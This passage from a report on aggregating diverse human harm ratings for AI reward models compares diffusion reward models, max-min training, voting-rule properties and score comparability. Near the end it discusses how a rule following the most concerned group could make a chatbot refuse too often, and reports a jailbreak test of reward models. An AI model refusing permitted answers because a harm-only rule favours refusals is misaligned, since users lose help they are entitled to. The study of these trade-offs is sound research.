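| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.846 |
| Same overall distribution for every reply | 1.030 | 1.019 |
| One score per reply | 1.032 | 0.995 |

The diffusion model was best on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it was best only on Wasserstein distance; giving every reply the same distribution did better on the other two. The diffusion model's distributions had separate peaks for 63% of the replies that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which raters differed by at most one point. A developer who treated separate peaks as a sign of disagreement would therefore get many false alarms.

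Wang and colleagues also found that 87% of the harmlessness examples in MultiPref had fully consistent labels, whereas raters took opposite sides on 46% of the examples when judging overall quality. The 87% figure doesn't show how much people would agree on a severity score, because MultiPref's raters chose which of two replies was more harmless, with an option for no preference. Raters can easily agree on that option if neither reply is harmful. The result is compatible with the disagreement in DICES and DIVE, whose items were chosen because they were provocative or disputed.

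### Max-min training

A distribution still leaves the developer to decide whose opinion counts. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group that the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' choices, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
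4. While training the chatbot, keep checking which group has the lowest average reward, and update the chatbot to raise it.

The method needs no demographic information, because it infers the groups from raters' choices. In the example, the worst group average is 4 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R, so max-min training favours Q. It would still favour Q if only one of the ten raters objected to P, even though P would then have a lower average score across all ten raters (0.4 against 0.9 for Q).

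Chakraborty and colleagues first showed how a single reward model fails a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices correctly. When the first group was ten times as large, that share fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each chatbot's replies to those of the untrained model. The max-min chatbot won 57.5% of the time by the first group's tastes and 60.0% by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model won 55.1% and 45.1% when the training data had ten times as many users from the first group as from the second. With equal numbers from each group, a single reward model produced a chatbot that won 56.0% and 52.0%. This is the fairer comparison, because the max-min method also learned from equal numbers.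 The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points.

The simulated users were also unusually easy to sort, and the method put all of them in the right group within four rounds. The low agreement within DIVE's groups suggests that real groups overlap much more. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training can be unstable and takes a lot of compute because it needs several reward models.

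### What the researchers tested the methods on

None of these papers tests its method on harm scores from a panel recruited for its diversity.

| Method | Data | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | People, with no information about groups |
| Max-min training | Film reviews and general instructions | A sentiment classifier, a preference for short text, and simulated users |
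| Ordinal probabilistic rewards | General preference data | Public datasets, with quality labels mostly from AI |
| Variance-aware rewards | Four general preference datasets | People or language models, with anchors from AI |
| Diffusion reward models | General quality ratings and comparisons | Public datasets, checked against repeated human ratings |

The closest evidence comes from the methods in the two previous sections. Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues, Orlikowski and colleagues used DICES-350, and Ali and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from two countries. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses real human preferences to compare goals other than average welfare, but those preferences concern kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems.

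### What a voting rule can guarantee

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by the properties those rules satisfy. Bachmann and colleagues apply several of these properties to AI systems. Under the majority criterion, an option that most people rank first must win. Unanimity means that an option cannot win if everyone prefers the same other option to it. Participation means that nobody gets a worse result by taking part than by staying away.

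| Rule | Choice from P, Q and R | Majority criterion | Unanimity | Participation | What must be comparable between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | P | yes | yes | yes | nothing |
| Highest Borda count | P | no | yes | yes | nothing |
| Lowest average score | Q | no | yes | yes | the size of each step on the scale |
| Lowest worst-group average | Q | no | yes | no | the steps and the level of each score |

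A developer must choose between protecting the three raters in the example and satisfying the majority criterion, because seven of the ten raters rank P first and the criterion therefore requires P to win.

The worst-group rule can fail the participation criterion, meaning that a rater can get a worse result by taking part than by staying away. Suppose the first group has one rater, who gives reply X a 2 and reply Y a 3, while the second group's averages are 2.5 for X and 1 for Y. The worst (highest) group averages are 2.5 for X and 3 for Y, so X wins. Now a lenient rater joins the first group and gives X a 0 and Y a 1. The first group's averages fall to 1 for X and 2 for Y. Y's worst average is now 2, while X's is still 2.5, so Y wins even though the new rater preferred X.

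Bachmann and colleagues don't expect an AI system to satisfy such properties perfectly. They suggest counting how often it violates them on a sample of inputs.

### Comparing one person's 4 with another's

The last column of the table matters most for harm ratings. If everyone rates every reply, a strict rater who adds one point to every score doesn't change which reply has the lowest average. But averaging still treats one person's step from 0 to 1 as equal to another's. The worst-group rule also requires a 4 to mean the same level of harm in every group.

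One way to make raters comparable is to rescale each person's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest 1. In the example, the seven raters' scores for P, Q and R become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other three raters' scores become 1, 0 and 0.25. P now has the lowest average, at 0.30 compared with 0.35 for Q, so the winner changes from Q to P. The rescaling is not neutral, because it treats the majority's range of two points as equal to the minority's range of four.

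*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) develops a general theory of this problem. It defines scores as comparable if they can be expressed in a common unit. It then shows that the most widely studied ways of combining preferences under uncertainty all add up scores but implicitly use different units. The theory makes the choice of unit explicit, but a developer still has to justify it.

Max-min training on comparisons has a more basic problem. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices but makes the group look better off relative to the others. Chakraborty and colleagues' published algorithm does not put the groups' rewards on a common scale, so arbitrary differences that arise in training could affect which group counts as worst off.

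Shared reference items can show that one group gives higher scores to the same items, as Black raters did in DIVE, but not why. If the group uses the scale more strictly, a developer should subtract the difference, as a Rasch model does. But if the images harm the group's members more, subtracting the difference removes the information that max-min training needs to protect them.

### Following the most concerned group

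The main argument for a cautious rule is that harm can be very unequal. In the example, choosing Q instead of P makes the result one point worse for seven raters and four points better for three. Supporters of max-min training would still choose Q if only one rater objected, because they don't think small benefits to many people can justify serious harm to a few. A group's concern can also be evidence of how severe the harm is, for instance if LGBTQ+ raters recognise hostile language that others miss.

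Critics can reply that such a rule leads to too many refusals. Almost everyone would give a polite refusal a harm score of 0, so a rule based only on harm would rank it above any answer that even one group found slightly harmful. The rule would also give every group a veto, including groups that object for bad reasons or exaggerate to get their way. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

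Rating errors make the veto worse. If each of 30 groups had an independent 5% chance of mistakenly rating a harmless reply above the cut-off, at least one group would block it 79% of the time.

The objection about refusals is weaker if the scores also include the harm of not answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The poorer students are the worst-off group here, and a max-min rule that counted usefulness would lead the chatbot to tell them about the grant.

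Their jailbreak experiment also suggests that a reward model can be cautious and still useful. When scoring replies at the 1st percentile, the model picked the more helpful one 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of jailbreaks, but it picked the more helpful reply 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers tested only how reward models ranked existing replies. They didn't train a chatbot to measure how often it refused borderline questions.

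The objection about vetoes is harder to answer because the most concerned group isn't always the one at risk. For the DIVE image whose prompt contained a racial slur, following the most concerned group would have meant overruling the Black raters, who all rated it safe.

A developer could instead limit each group's veto by its size. Bachmann and colleagues mention the proportional veto core, a concept from voting theory, as a way to rule out undesirable model designs, and the same idea could apply to replies. A group can block only a share of the options smaller than its share of the voters. With ten possible replies, three of ten raters could block two, while a single rater could block none. If the only replies were P, Q and R, the three raters couldn't block any, so P could still win.
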